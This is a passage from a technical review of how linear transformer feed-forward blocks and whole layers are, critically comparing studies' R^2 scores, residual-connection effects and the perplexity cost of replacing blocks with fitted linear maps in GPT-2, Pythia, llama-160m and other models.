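| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
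| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Eight of the 36 blocks score 0.90 or more, and eleven score below 0.50. Neighbouring blocks can differ greatly, as in llama-160m, where block 3 scores 0.98 and block 4 scores 0.39. Whipp finds no rule such as "early blocks are nonlinear, late blocks are linear". But BERT's U-shaped pattern partly reappears in GPT-2 and llama-160m. Their six middle blocks (4 to 9) average 0.34 and 0.44, while the other six average 0.79 and 0.74. In Pythia the two averages are close (0.77 and 0.81), and the least linear block is block 1.

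Repeating the measurement would probably leave most of these scores about the same but change some of them. GPT-2's block 2 stayed at 0.996 across the five consecutive parts of the text, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. GPT-2's block 10 varied most, with three scores between 0.43 and 0.74. In llama-160m, block 1 scored 0.47 in the survey and 0.40 in the run with about twice as many tokens, and block 10 scored 0.56 and 0.53. Here too, the choice of text is the likely reason, since more tokens should raise a held-out score.

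Whipp repeated the survey on two books from other genres, *Moby-Dick* and a collection of mathematical puzzles by Henry Dudeney, again using about 15,000 tokens per block. For each model, the twelve scores from either book correlated with the Wikipedia scores at between 0.95 and 0.99. Correlations this high are easy to get when scores range from 0.2 to nearly 1, so the size of the shifts is more informative. Scores shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most. The differences between the models are much larger than these shifts, so the choice of corpus does not explain them. Whipp tested only English prose, not source code or other languages.

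Whipp fitted new maps on each book, so the stable scores don't show whether a map fitted on one kind of text works on another. A block can be equally linear on Wikipedia and on *Moby-Dick* but require a different matrix for each.

### Two kinds of high score

GPT-2's block 2 and Pythia's block 0 both look close to linear in the table, but they have little else in common. Whipp separates them by effective rank and by the median per-feature $R^2$. The blocks with the highest scores for which the paper gives all three numbers are these, along with GPT-2's block 0:

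| Block | $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ | Median per-feature $R^2$ | Effective rank (of 768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |

In Pythia's block 0, the linear map predicts a typical output coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.89 and needs hundreds of directions to do so. This block is close to linear in the ordinary sense. In GPT-2's block 2, the $R^2$ for a typical coordinate is only 0.16. The pooled $R^2$ is 0.996 only because more than 99% of the output variance lies in a single direction that the linear map predicts well.

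Whipp treats low rank and a low per-feature score as one pattern, and lists blocks 3 and 11 of llama-160m under it as well. Pythia's block 11 fits the pattern badly, since its rank is 4 but its median coordinate scores 0.90. A block can have low rank without low per-feature scores because, if one dominant output direction has a noticeable component in every coordinate, predicting that direction predicts every coordinate fairly well. The scores stay low in most coordinates when the direction has a noticeable component in only a few.

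Whipp does not explain why one direction dominates. A likely cause is a phenomenon known from larger models, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream take on enormous values (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear suddenly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump mainly to the feed-forward block of one early layer, where the first token's vector grows to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others.

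A rough calculation shows that this could produce GPT-2's score. In Whipp's 128-token stretches, one token in 128 is a first token. Suppose block 2 gives all first tokens the same output vector, $m$ times as long as a typical output. Suppose also that a linear map can recognise first tokens but can predict nothing at all about the other outputs. The first tokens then add about $m^2/128$ times the ordinary variance, all of it predictable, so

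$$R^2 \approx \frac{m^2/128}{1 + m^2/128}.$$

This reaches 0.996 at $m \approx 180$, so the block could be completely nonlinear on 127 of 128 tokens and still have the highest score in the survey.

The positions of the low-rank blocks fit this account. They are early blocks in all three models, where the large values would arise, and the last blocks of Pythia and llama-160m, where a block would have to cancel those values by adding equally large ones of opposite sign to the residual stream. But this is a conjecture about Whipp's three models. One could test it by refitting without the first token of every stretch. If the score of GPT-2's block 2 then fell towards 0.16, the block would not be linear in any useful sense for ordinary tokens.

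Whipp argues that the 0.996 is meaningful for the model's behaviour because substituting the linear map raises perplexity by only 0.77 points. But the 0.77 figure is for block 1, not block 2.

### TinyLlama and larger models

To check the effect of scale, Whipp also measured an early and a deep gated block of the larger TinyLlama. The linear maps scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on these blocks, lower than on any block in the survey.

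According to the correction for sample size, having too few tokens lowered these scores by 0.08 to 0.16, which explains only part of the gap to the smaller llama-160m. If a block of TinyLlama's width had a true score of 0.47, like block 1 of llama-160m, a fit on 12,000 rows should still have given about 0.36.

Another of Whipp's results is ambiguous for the same reason. A small two-layer network with GELU, trained on the same recorded pairs, reached 0.09 on the early block and 0.25 on the deep one. Some of the 0.25 may be linear signal that the exact fit missed, rather than structure that no linear map can capture, because a network trained for a limited number of steps is less prone than an exact solution to fit accidents of the sample. Fitting on 200,000 tokens would take little compute and would settle the question by reducing the extra error to about 1% of the remainder's variance.

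Even exact scores for these two blocks would be little guide to the rest of TinyLlama, because scores can vary widely within a model. Two blocks picked at random from llama-160m might have scored 0.98 and 0.90, or 0.39 and 0.37. TinyLlama is therefore weak evidence that gated blocks become less linear with size, and the same survey has no other evidence on this question.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, went up to Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The scores rise steadily with depth in the five layers reported:

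| Layer of Mistral 7B | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

Salfati interprets the rise to mean that early layers build features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. But the scores cover whole layers, not just feed-forward blocks, because Salfati fitted one map to everything a layer adds to the residual stream, including attention. For GPT-2, this gives about 0.95 at every depth, even in layers whose feed-forward blocks score 0.2 to 0.3 in Whipp's survey.

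The Mistral fit also used only 8,192 tokens for 4,096 input dimensions. Without a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, such a fit to pure noise would reach an $R^2$ of 0.5 on its own data and about −1 on new data, so the scores depend heavily on the penalty Salfati used. A fixed penalty has less effect when inputs are large, and residual stream vectors usually grow with depth. If the penalty was the same in every layer, it would have lowered the scores of early layers most, which could explain some of the rise from 0.17 to 0.93.

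No $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ scores seem to have been published for feed-forward blocks by themselves in models larger than TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Balogh fitted linear maps in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but reports the resulting change in perplexity rather than how well the maps fit. Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, also seem to be unmeasured. A single linear map for the whole layer would not separate the nonlinearity of each network from the switching between them, so it would be useful to fit a map for each network as well.

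### Does training or architecture set the score?

Whipp argues that per-block linear recoverability is learned rather than determined by the architecture. The evidence is that GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have widely different recoverability profiles, although they have the same width, depth and activation function.

This comparison shows that GELU blocks of a given size are not all about equally linear, but the cause may be architecture rather than training. GPT-2 runs attention and feed-forward blocks in sequence, while Pythia runs them in parallel. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, while Pythia uses rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. Their training data also differed. Any of these differences could explain the different profiles.

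In one sense the score is clearly learned, because training moves it far from its initial value. Consider a GELU block of GPT-2's width with random weights, using a standard deviation of 0.02 as in GPT-2's code and all biases at zero. A normalised input has a squared length of about 768, so the input to each activation function has a variance of about $768 \times 0.02^2 = 0.307$. By symmetry the average slope of GELU is 1/2, so for roughly Gaussian inputs the linear part of each neuron's output has a variance of $0.307/4 = 0.077$, out of a total of 0.095. With random output weights, the nonlinear parts of different neurons neither add up nor cancel on average, so the whole block has an $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ of about $0.077/0.095 = 0.81$.

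For a gated block with random weights, the same calculation gives about 0.06, because both factors of each product average close to zero. Ten of GPT-2's twelve trained blocks are below their random-weight value of 0.81, while all twelve of llama-160m's are far above 0.06. If the real models started near these values, training made most of GPT-2's blocks less linear and llama-160m's blocks more linear. The two models' trained profiles overlap, even though their architectures set very different starting points.

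Belrose and Rigg saw such a change in their small MNIST network. The network became more linear during the first few hundred training steps. Somewhere between 500 and 1,000 steps, the share of variance that the linear map failed to explain began to rise sharply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. This result comes from one small digit classifier, so it shows only that training can change linearity a great deal while the architecture stays the same.

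Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, compared individual neurons in a trained and an untrained GPT-2. In the last block of the trained model, seven neurons are active on most tokens and another, number 2,123, is mostly silent. Neuron 2,123 fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are active and on 94.7% when none of them is. In the untrained model, which has random weights, it fires on about 78% of tokens regardless of the other seven. So the pattern comes from training, but Balogh compared only one model of each kind, which leaves open whether a second training run would produce a similar pattern.

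The version of Whipp's claim worth arguing about is whether the same architecture, trained again, would end up with a different profile. Balogh's first paper suggests a rival explanation. Balogh found that replacing a block with its linear map degrades GPT-2 models much less than Pythia models. Balogh considers the parallel layout together with the position encoding the likely cause, but did not test this. In the parallel layout, a feed-forward block cannot use the output of attention in the same layer, which might change how much nonlinear work the block has to do.

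The two studies order the models differently, which is a problem for this explanation. Balogh's GPT-2 models are the more linear ones when judged by perplexity, but in Whipp's survey Pythia-160m has a higher average $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ than the smallest GPT-2, 0.79 against 0.57. The two papers used different sizes of GPT-2, but even in Whipp's two small models, replacing a block mostly degrades Pythia more. A poor linear fit therefore doesn't explain why Pythia is harmed more. Layout might still matter in a different way, by affecting how much the rest of the model depends on the nonlinear remainder.

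The third model in Whipp's survey gives a further hint. Like other LLaMA-type models, llama-160m runs its blocks in sequence, as GPT-2 does, but uses rotary encoding, as Pythia does. Calculated from the twelve scores per model, the correlations between profiles are:

| Pair of models | Correlation | Shared layout | Shared position encoding | Shared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia-160m | −0.23 | no | no | yes |
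| GPT-2 and llama-160m | 0.44 | yes | no | no |
| Pythia-160m and llama-160m | 0.68 | no | yes | no |

The closest match is between Pythia and llama-160m, which have different layouts and different kinds of feed-forward block. Both score high at blocks 0, 3 and 11 and dip at block 1. If layout were the main influence, llama-160m should resemble GPT-2 more closely. But twelve blocks are too few to tell 0.44 from 0.68 with any confidence, and the blocks that make Pythia and llama-160m look alike include the low-rank ones, whose scores may reflect a handful of tokens. The table makes explanations based on layout alone less likely, but it can't establish that position encoding is what matters.

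Balogh's Pythia results are also evidence against a fixed architectural pattern. Among the blocks tested, the one whose replacement degrades the model most is block 2 in the 160-million-parameter model, block 6 at 410 million, block 2 at 1 billion and block 0 at 2.8 billion. All four models have the parallel layout and rotary encoding, but they differ in depth and width. Balogh tested only five or six blocks in each of the three smaller models, so replacing an untested block in those models might degrade them more.

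Separating the explanations would require training new models. One could train an architecture of about 160 million parameters several times on the same data with different random seeds and compare the profiles, then train the same number of copies with only the layout changed, from sequential to parallel. If copies that differ only in their seed disagree about as much as GPT-2 and Pythia do, Whipp is right in the strong sense. If they agree closely and the parallel copies share a different profile, Balogh's explanation becomes much more plausible. The same design could test the effects of position encoding and training data. Profiles that followed the data would be learned but also predictable, which "learned, not architectural" does not obviously suggest.

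## Why whole layers look more linear than their feed-forward blocks

In Whipp's survey, single feed-forward blocks score between 0.22 and 0.996, and most score below 0.9. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known result on the subject, linearity scores of about 0.99, but these are for whole layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, so unlike the two 2026 preprints it has passed peer review.

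Whipp predicts what one feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues predict the whole stream after a layer from the whole stream before it. The layer includes attention, normalisation, the feed-forward block and the residual connection, which copies the layer's input into its output.

To compute their score, put the vectors of $n$ tokens before the layer into the rows of a table $X$, and the vectors of the same tokens after it into $Y$. Subtract the column means, then divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ for the results,

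$$S = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2.$$

The formula adapts Procrustes analysis, an older method that compares two clouds of points using only rotations and reflections. Here $A$ can be any $d \times d$ matrix, so it can undo any rescaling of $X$. Dividing $Y$ by its size turns the squared error into a share of variance. $S$ is therefore the pooled $R^2$ of the best linear map, calculated on the same tokens used to fit it. Because $S$ is the same kind of number as $R^2_{\text{lin}}$, we can calculate exactly how the residual connection changes it.

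### What the residual connection adds to the score

Write $y = x + \delta$, where $x$ is a token's vector before the layer and $\delta$ is everything the layer adds. Let $V_x$, $V_\delta$ and $V_y$ be the variances of the three, summed over coordinates. Predicting $y$ from $x$ is the same task as predicting $\delta$ from $x$, because any matrix $A$ for the first corresponds to $A - I$ for the second, with identical errors. Call the smallest achievable error variance $E$. The scores for the whole stream and for the layer's addition are then

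$$S = 1 - \frac{E}{V_y}, \qquad S_\delta = 1 - \frac{E}{V_\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - S = (1 - S_\delta)\,\frac{V_\delta}{V_y}.$$

Suppose a layer's addition has 4% of the stream's variance and is uncorrelated with the stream, so no linear map can predict any of it. Then $S_\delta = 0$, $E = V_\delta = 0.04\,V_x$, and $V_y = 1.04\,V_x$. The score is $1/1.04$, or about 0.96, even though the layer's own contribution has no linear part. If the addition has 1% of the stream's variance, it is about a tenth as long as the stream's typical deviation from its mean, and the score is 0.99. If it is half as long as that deviation, the score is still 0.80.

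The best linear map in this example is the identity, so the score is high because the layer hardly changed the vector. This small change could still be nonlinear.

The formula also shows that a layer score of 0.99 can correspond to very different values of $S_\delta$, depending on the variance of the layer's output. If the output has 1% of the variance of the new stream, $S_\delta$ is 0. At 4% it is 0.75, and at 10% it is 0.90.

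Razzhigaev and colleagues report that what each layer adds to the residual stream has a very low norm compared with the stream itself, and that the score falls significantly once they subtract the layer's input from its output. They attribute the fall to this low norm. The formula supports their explanation, because subtracting the input leaves $E$ unchanged and replaces $V_y$ in the denominator with the much smaller $V_\delta$.

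The derivation applies to any network with residual connections whose layers make small additions, so it gives no reason to expect near-perfect linearity only in transformer decoders, the models that predict text from left to right. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the linearity "exclusive to transformer decoders", while its limitations section says only that the findings may not carry over to encoders.

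Later papers don't always include this qualification. Salfati cites the study for the claim that transformer blocks are approximately linear, with scores above 0.99 in many layers, but doesn't mention the fall in scores. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions it, but describes the relationship as weakening "when residual connections are removed". That wording suggests that the model was altered, but Razzhigaev and colleagues only subtracted one recorded vector from another.

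Simpler measures of similarity between layers have the same problem. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that the activations of single coordinates correlate above 0.8 between successive layers, even in the earliest layers. If a layer adds an uncorrelated term to a coordinate, and the term has $v$ times the coordinate's variance, the correlation between the old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+v}$. This is still 0.8 when $v$ is 0.56, so a layer could add a nonlinear term with more than half the coordinate's variance and show the same correlation.

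Balogh makes the residual argument in words, as a possible reason why feed-forward blocks look so linear. But the residual addition cannot raise a block's $R^2_{\text{lin}}$, because Balogh and Whipp both record the block's output before the addition. It could help explain why replacing a block often does little harm.

Attention, by contrast, lowers the score. The matrix $A$ is applied only to the token's own vector, so anything attention brings in from other tokens counts as error unless $A$ can predict it from that vector. A layer that computed a fixed weighted average over neighbouring tokens would be exactly linear in all of them together and still score below 1. The low scores after subtraction therefore don't measure nonlinearity alone either.

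### Most of the variance is in a few directions

Like $R^2_{\text{lin}}$, the score depends mostly on high-variance directions, and the variance in GPT-2's stream is unevenly spread. Salfati found that two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, and 64 hold about 99%. A linear map that predicted those 64 perfectly and predicted only the mean for the other 704 would score about 0.99.

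The other 704 directions matter a great deal to the model. When Salfati projected the stream onto the 64 leading directions in blocks 3 to 8, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. With 256 directions, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, it was still 145. These figures combine the damage from several layers, so the damage at any one of them is smaller. But they show that a model can depend heavily on the last 1% of variance, which is the share that a score of 0.99 leaves unexplained.

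Salfati's score for GPT-2, which also leaves out the layer's input, is a flat 0.95 across layers, which seems to contradict the fall that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. The method probably produced that number. Salfati let the linear map predict only the leading directions of the layer's addition, enough to cover 95% of its variance, so the score could hardly exceed 0.95 however linear the layer was. If every layer reached that ceiling, every score would be 0.95. The table also lists 0.95 for layers 15, 25 and 31 of GPT-2, which has only 12 layers, so it is presumably one rounded value for the whole model. It suggests that a linear map predicts the few strongest directions of each addition well, but is no evidence about the rest.

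### A score computed on its own training data

Razzhigaev and colleagues don't mention held-out tokens or state how many tokens they used for each fit. The formula as printed scores the map on the same data used to fit it, so even pure noise would score about $d/(n-1)$ with $d$ inputs and $n$ tokens. With 8,192 tokens, as in Salfati's fits, that score would be 0.5 at width 4,096 and 0.09 at width 768.

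This changes the scores for the whole stream little in absolute terms, because their error is already small. The layer with a true score of 0.96 would show 0.98. The scores with the input subtracted can rise much more. A true $S_\delta$ of 0.3 would appear as 0.65 at width 4,096 and as 0.37 at width 768. Unless the number of tokens is known, these scores are best treated as upper bounds, and comparing them between models of different widths is unreliable.

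*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) later applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take images as well as text. Its 16 examples yielded 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens, each a vector of length 4,096. Because there are fewer text tokens than dimensions, some matrix will normally fit them exactly, whatever the layer does. The main exception is the first layer, where repeated words can enter with identical vectors and leave with different ones. The near-perfect text scores therefore carry almost no information. There are enough image tokens for a meaningful fit, though pure noise would still score about 0.19.

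Mussabayev and Mussabayev also define a second score that is meant to leave out the residual part. It replaces the target $\tilde Y$ by $\tilde Y - \tilde X$ but does not divide by the size of that difference. Since

$$\tilde X A - (\tilde Y - \tilde X) = \tilde X(A + I) - \tilde Y,$$

and $A$ can be any matrix, the minimum is the same as before. If their code follows the printed formula, the second score is the first one again, which would explain why they found both to be high.

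*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the original group, uses the same kind of fit to compute an error for each token, and covers 13 models, including some from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. It does not mention held-out tokens either. No replication seems to have measured whole layers on held-out tokens while also subtracting the input and counting all the remaining variance.

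### How the score changes in training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also followed the score through training. In every model with public intermediate checkpoints that they examined, the average score fell gradually during pretraining. They then fine-tuned seven models on three question-answering and inference tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark and on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. The score rose in all 28 combinations. The following rows from their table include the largest and the smallest increase:

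| Model | MultiRC | BoolQ | CB | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.055 | 0.382 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.194 |
| GPT-2 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.038 |

The median of the 28 increases is 0.06. The score that rises during fine-tuning has the input subtracted, while the score that falls during pretraining is $S$, which includes the residual part. Because these are different quantities, the two trends don't establish the paper's conclusion that pretraining makes layers more nonlinear and fine-tuning partly reverses this.

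$S$ can fall because a layer's addition grows relative to the stream, even if the layer becomes no more nonlinear. Suppose half the variance of the addition is always linearly predictable, and the addition grows from 2% to 8% of the new stream's variance during training. Then $S$ falls from 0.99 to 0.96, although $S_\delta$ stays at 0.5. Telling the two explanations apart would require plotting $S_\delta$ over the same checkpoints.

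The rise during fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because $S_\delta$ does not depend on the size of the additions. The rise could still come from variance shifting between directions. Razzhigaev and colleagues treated the SuperGLUE tasks as yes-or-no classification, and a model trained this way may move much of its variance into a few directions that separate the two answers. If those directions are easy to predict, the pooled score rises even if the other directions stay as nonlinear as before.

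They also tried to lower linearity on purpose. They pretrained small models with the Mistral architecture, at 150 and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-style text, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\cos} = \lambda\sum_i \big(1 - \cos(h_i, h_{i-1})\big),$$

where $h_i$ is a token's vector after layer $i$. The penalty pulls neighbouring layers together. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the average SuperGLUE result rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one. GPT-4's average rating of the stories they wrote rose from 5.39 to 6.08 and from 4.86 to 5.44. The tables give one value per model without any spread between runs, and on SuperGLUE four of the ten results for the smaller model got worse.

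The penalty lowered $S_\delta$, the linearity of the layers measured without the residual part. Making neighbouring vectors more alike makes the layers' additions smaller, which raises $S$, but $S_\delta$ can still fall because it measures only the linearity of the additions themselves. Razzhigaev and colleagues guess that the model compensates for the reduced variety between layers by strengthening its nonlinear processing, and they say that this needs more study.

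There may be a simpler explanation. If a layer adds a linear function of the token's own vector, later blocks can get much the same effect by adjusting their input weights, apart from what normalisation changes. They can't replace a nonlinear addition so easily. A model penalised for changing its vectors could therefore lose the linear changes first, leaving additions that are smaller and mostly nonlinear. Measuring $E$ and $V_\delta$ separately, with and without the penalty, would help distinguish the two explanations. If $V_\delta$ shrinks while $E$ stays about the same, the model has only lost linear changes. If $E$ grows, the nonlinear part of the additions has grown.

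### From one layer to many

Razzhigaev and colleagues used the score to choose layers to remove, starting with the most linear, and found that they could remove a few with little loss in performance. Deleting a layer replaces its map with the identity, so this result mainly confirms that some layers change the stream little. They also tried replacing the removed layers with fitted linear maps, which they trained further to imitate the original layers' outputs. This raised perplexity less than deletion did, but the extra training makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from linear structure.

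Small errors in the linear fit to each layer add up over a deep model. Suppose each of 32 layers adds 1% of the current variance in a form that no linear map can predict. Every layer scores 0.99, but the best linear map from the first vector to the last has an $R^2$ of $1/1.01^{32}$, about 0.73. With additions of 4% it is 0.29. A series of exactly linear maps is itself linear, so any nonlinearity in the result has to come from the parts that the linear fits miss. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a series of linear transformations might together encode nonlinear representations, which is impossible if the transformations are exactly linear. They also suggest that rare features on a few tokens may be highly nonlinear and have a large influence on the model's behaviour, which fits this better.

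A separate argument for linearity is that the residual stream is a sum of block outputs. Researchers sometimes use this to justify tools such as the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to vectors from earlier layers, or steering vectors, which they add to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that the stream is linear in the outputs of the blocks, each with weight 1, but that the same holds for a network without residual connections, where the last output has weight 1 and all earlier ones have weight 0. Every layered network is linear in this sense, so this linearity doesn't justify any particular method.

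The residual stream's values at later layers are not a linear function of its values at earlier ones. Adding a vector $v$ at one layer changes the input to later layers, whose activation functions, normalisation and attention respond nonlinearly, so the final vector generally does not change by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, perhaps because residual connections make functions that allow it easy to learn, but argues that each method needs to be justified by its results.

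A score of 0.99 does not answer this objection, because it measures how well a linear map predicts the next layer on vectors from ordinary text, and an intervention produces vectors that may not occur there. Salfati ran into this difficulty when trying to replace whole layers. Replacing Mistral 7B's last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71 points, but replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151. Salfati attributes this partly to errors adding up along the residual stream, and partly to each replacement changing the inputs of later layers, which makes the linear maps fitted there less accurate.

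## What happens when a block is replaced by a linear map

Replacing one feed-forward block is a more controlled test than replacing a whole layer, because attention, normalisation and all the other blocks keep their original weights. The test compares perplexity on text not used for fitting, before and after the block is swapped for its fitted linear map. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a given percentage rise in perplexity always corresponds to the same rise in loss. A 2% rise means the loss went up by ln 1.02, or about 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and a 100% rise means it went up by 0.69 nats.

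Balogh ran this test on six models, using Wikipedia text:

| Model | Width | Blocks tested | Cheapest block | Most expensive block | Block 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 1 to 23 | +1.6% (block 8) | +12.3% (block 23) | no figure |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | all 36 | +0.4% (block 5) | +3.7% (block 31) | +1.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (block 5) | +118% (block 2) | +17% |
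| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (block 12) | +29% (block 6) | +9.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (block 6) | +32% (block 2) | +27% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | all 32 | +1.9% (block 10) | +513% (block 0) | +513% |

Replacing almost any single block does little harm to the two GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of blocks 2 to 15 degrades performance by 1.6% to 2.5%, and only the last block has a clearly large effect. Balogh also calls replacing block 0 of that model catastrophic, but gives no figure. The Pythia models degrade more, and less evenly. Balogh states that every model has middle blocks whose replacement degrades performance by under 4%, but the smallest degradation among the tested blocks of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B is about twice that.

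### Pythia's first block

Fitting the maps on 10,000 tokens, as Balogh does, adds about 34% to their error variance for Pythia-2.8B and 11% for GPT-2 Medium. If small errors raise the loss in proportion to their variance, replacing block 10 of Pythia-2.8B with the best linear map would raise perplexity by about 1.4% instead of 1.9%. The same correction also gives about 1.4% for the GPT-2 Medium block whose replacement raises perplexity least. But the correction can't explain the large increases in the smaller Pythia models. For Pythia-160M, the extra variance is only 8%, yet replacing block 2 more than doubles perplexity.

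The small sample may have distorted the result far more for block 0. With Pythia's parallel layout and rotary encoding, the input to the first feed-forward block depends only on the current token, so every occurrence of "the" gives the same row in the regression. Ten thousand tokens of Wikipedia text contain perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 distinct tokens, so for Pythia-2.8B the regression had about as many different rows as coefficients per output. A linear map can then reproduce the block's output for nearly every token in the sample and still be badly wrong for tokens outside it.

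This could explain why the degradation from replacing block 0 jumps from 27% in Pythia-1B to 513% in Pythia-2.8B. Balogh describes the jump as a sharp threshold that depends on the architecture, because GPT-2 Large shows nothing like it. But GPT-2 Large adds position vectors and runs attention first, so nearly all its rows are different. Since the output of Pythia's first block depends only on the token, one can easily get a better fit by running the block on each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and fitting the map to all of them. Until someone does this, the 513% figure is poor evidence that the block is unusually nonlinear.

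The repeated rows also affect Whipp's measurement of block 0 in Pythia-160m. The linear map has an $R^2$ of 0.92 on held-out tokens, but most of those tokens also occur in the fitting data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the map handles rarer words. Replacing the block with the map raised perplexity by 52 points. Balogh found a 17% increase for the same block, which is only about 8 points from a starting perplexity of 45. The two results would agree only if Whipp's starting perplexity for this model were above 300, which is unlikely, since it is 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m. It is unclear why the results disagree.

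### Close fits that cost a lot

The table below lists the blocks that can be compared in nats using Whipp's figures. The last column is calculated from each model's starting perplexity.

| Block | $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ | Rise in perplexity (points) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
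| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.68 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 | 1.05 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.47 | 19 | 0.38 |
| TinyLlama, two blocks | 0.04–0.07 | 2.9–5.1 | 0.14–0.23 |

In llama-160m, the two blocks that a linear map fits best are also the two whose replacement raises perplexity most. Whipp found the same on *Moby-Dick*, where the maps for blocks 0 and 3 had $R^2$ values of 0.95 and 0.98 and raised perplexity by 72 and 57 points. In TinyLlama, the maps predict almost none of the blocks' output, yet they raise perplexity by far fewer points than those two. TinyLlama's baseline perplexity is only 19.8, however, so even these smaller increases amount to between 15% and 26%.

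Balogh's GPT-2 results probably include more linear maps that fit poorly but raise perplexity only slightly. Balogh reports no fit scores, but linear fits to the middle blocks of the smallest GPT-2 mostly have an $R^2$ between 0.22 and 0.40. If the fits are similar in GPT-2 Medium, maps that miss most of the variance in its middle blocks raise perplexity by only about 2%.

To see why fit and cost can differ so much, write $e$ for the error that the map adds to the residual stream at one token. For small errors, the change in the model's loss is approximately

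$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot e + \tfrac12\, e^\top H e,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. $R^2$ depends only on the average squared length of $e$ relative to the variance of the block's output. The cost also depends on how large that output is, which way $e$ points, and how sensitive the later layers are in that direction.

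A block whose map has a higher $R^2$ can still have a larger error if the block's output is larger. If one block's output has a variance of 100 and its map has an $R^2$ of 0.96, the error has a variance of 4. If another block's output has a variance of 1 and its map predicts none of it, the error has a variance of only 1. The direction of the error can matter even more. Suppose the second derivative of the loss is 200 along one direction and 1 along another. An error of length 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 1 nat, while an error of length 1 along the second raises it by half a nat, even though its squared length is a hundred times larger.

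Whipp gives an example of this in llama-160m. Adding a few product terms to the linear map for block 0 raised $R^2$ by only 0.002, which removed about a twentieth of the error, but the damage from replacing the block fell from 76 points to 43. Measured in nats, that twentieth of the error accounted for about a third of the damage. The same addition reduced the damage from 40 points to 12 for block 3, and in Pythia-160m from 63 to 33 for block 1 and from 56 to 27 for block 2. From block 4 onwards it made almost no difference.

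All these blocks are early. Errors in an early block's output reach every later layer, and the residual stream usually still has a small norm at that point, so after normalisation an error of a given size changes the next block's input more. But replacing GPT-2's early blocks does little damage, so position can't be the whole explanation. Llama-160m's block 3 is also one of the low-rank blocks, so its linear map may get most of the output badly wrong despite scoring 0.98.

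To test whether the damage depends on the direction of the linear map's error or only on its size, one could add random noise with the same variance as that error to the block's output and measure how much the model's performance drops. If the noise did as much damage as the map, the later layers would be sensitive to any disturbance there. If the map did much more damage, it would be missing something that the model specifically uses.

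### Compared with no block at all

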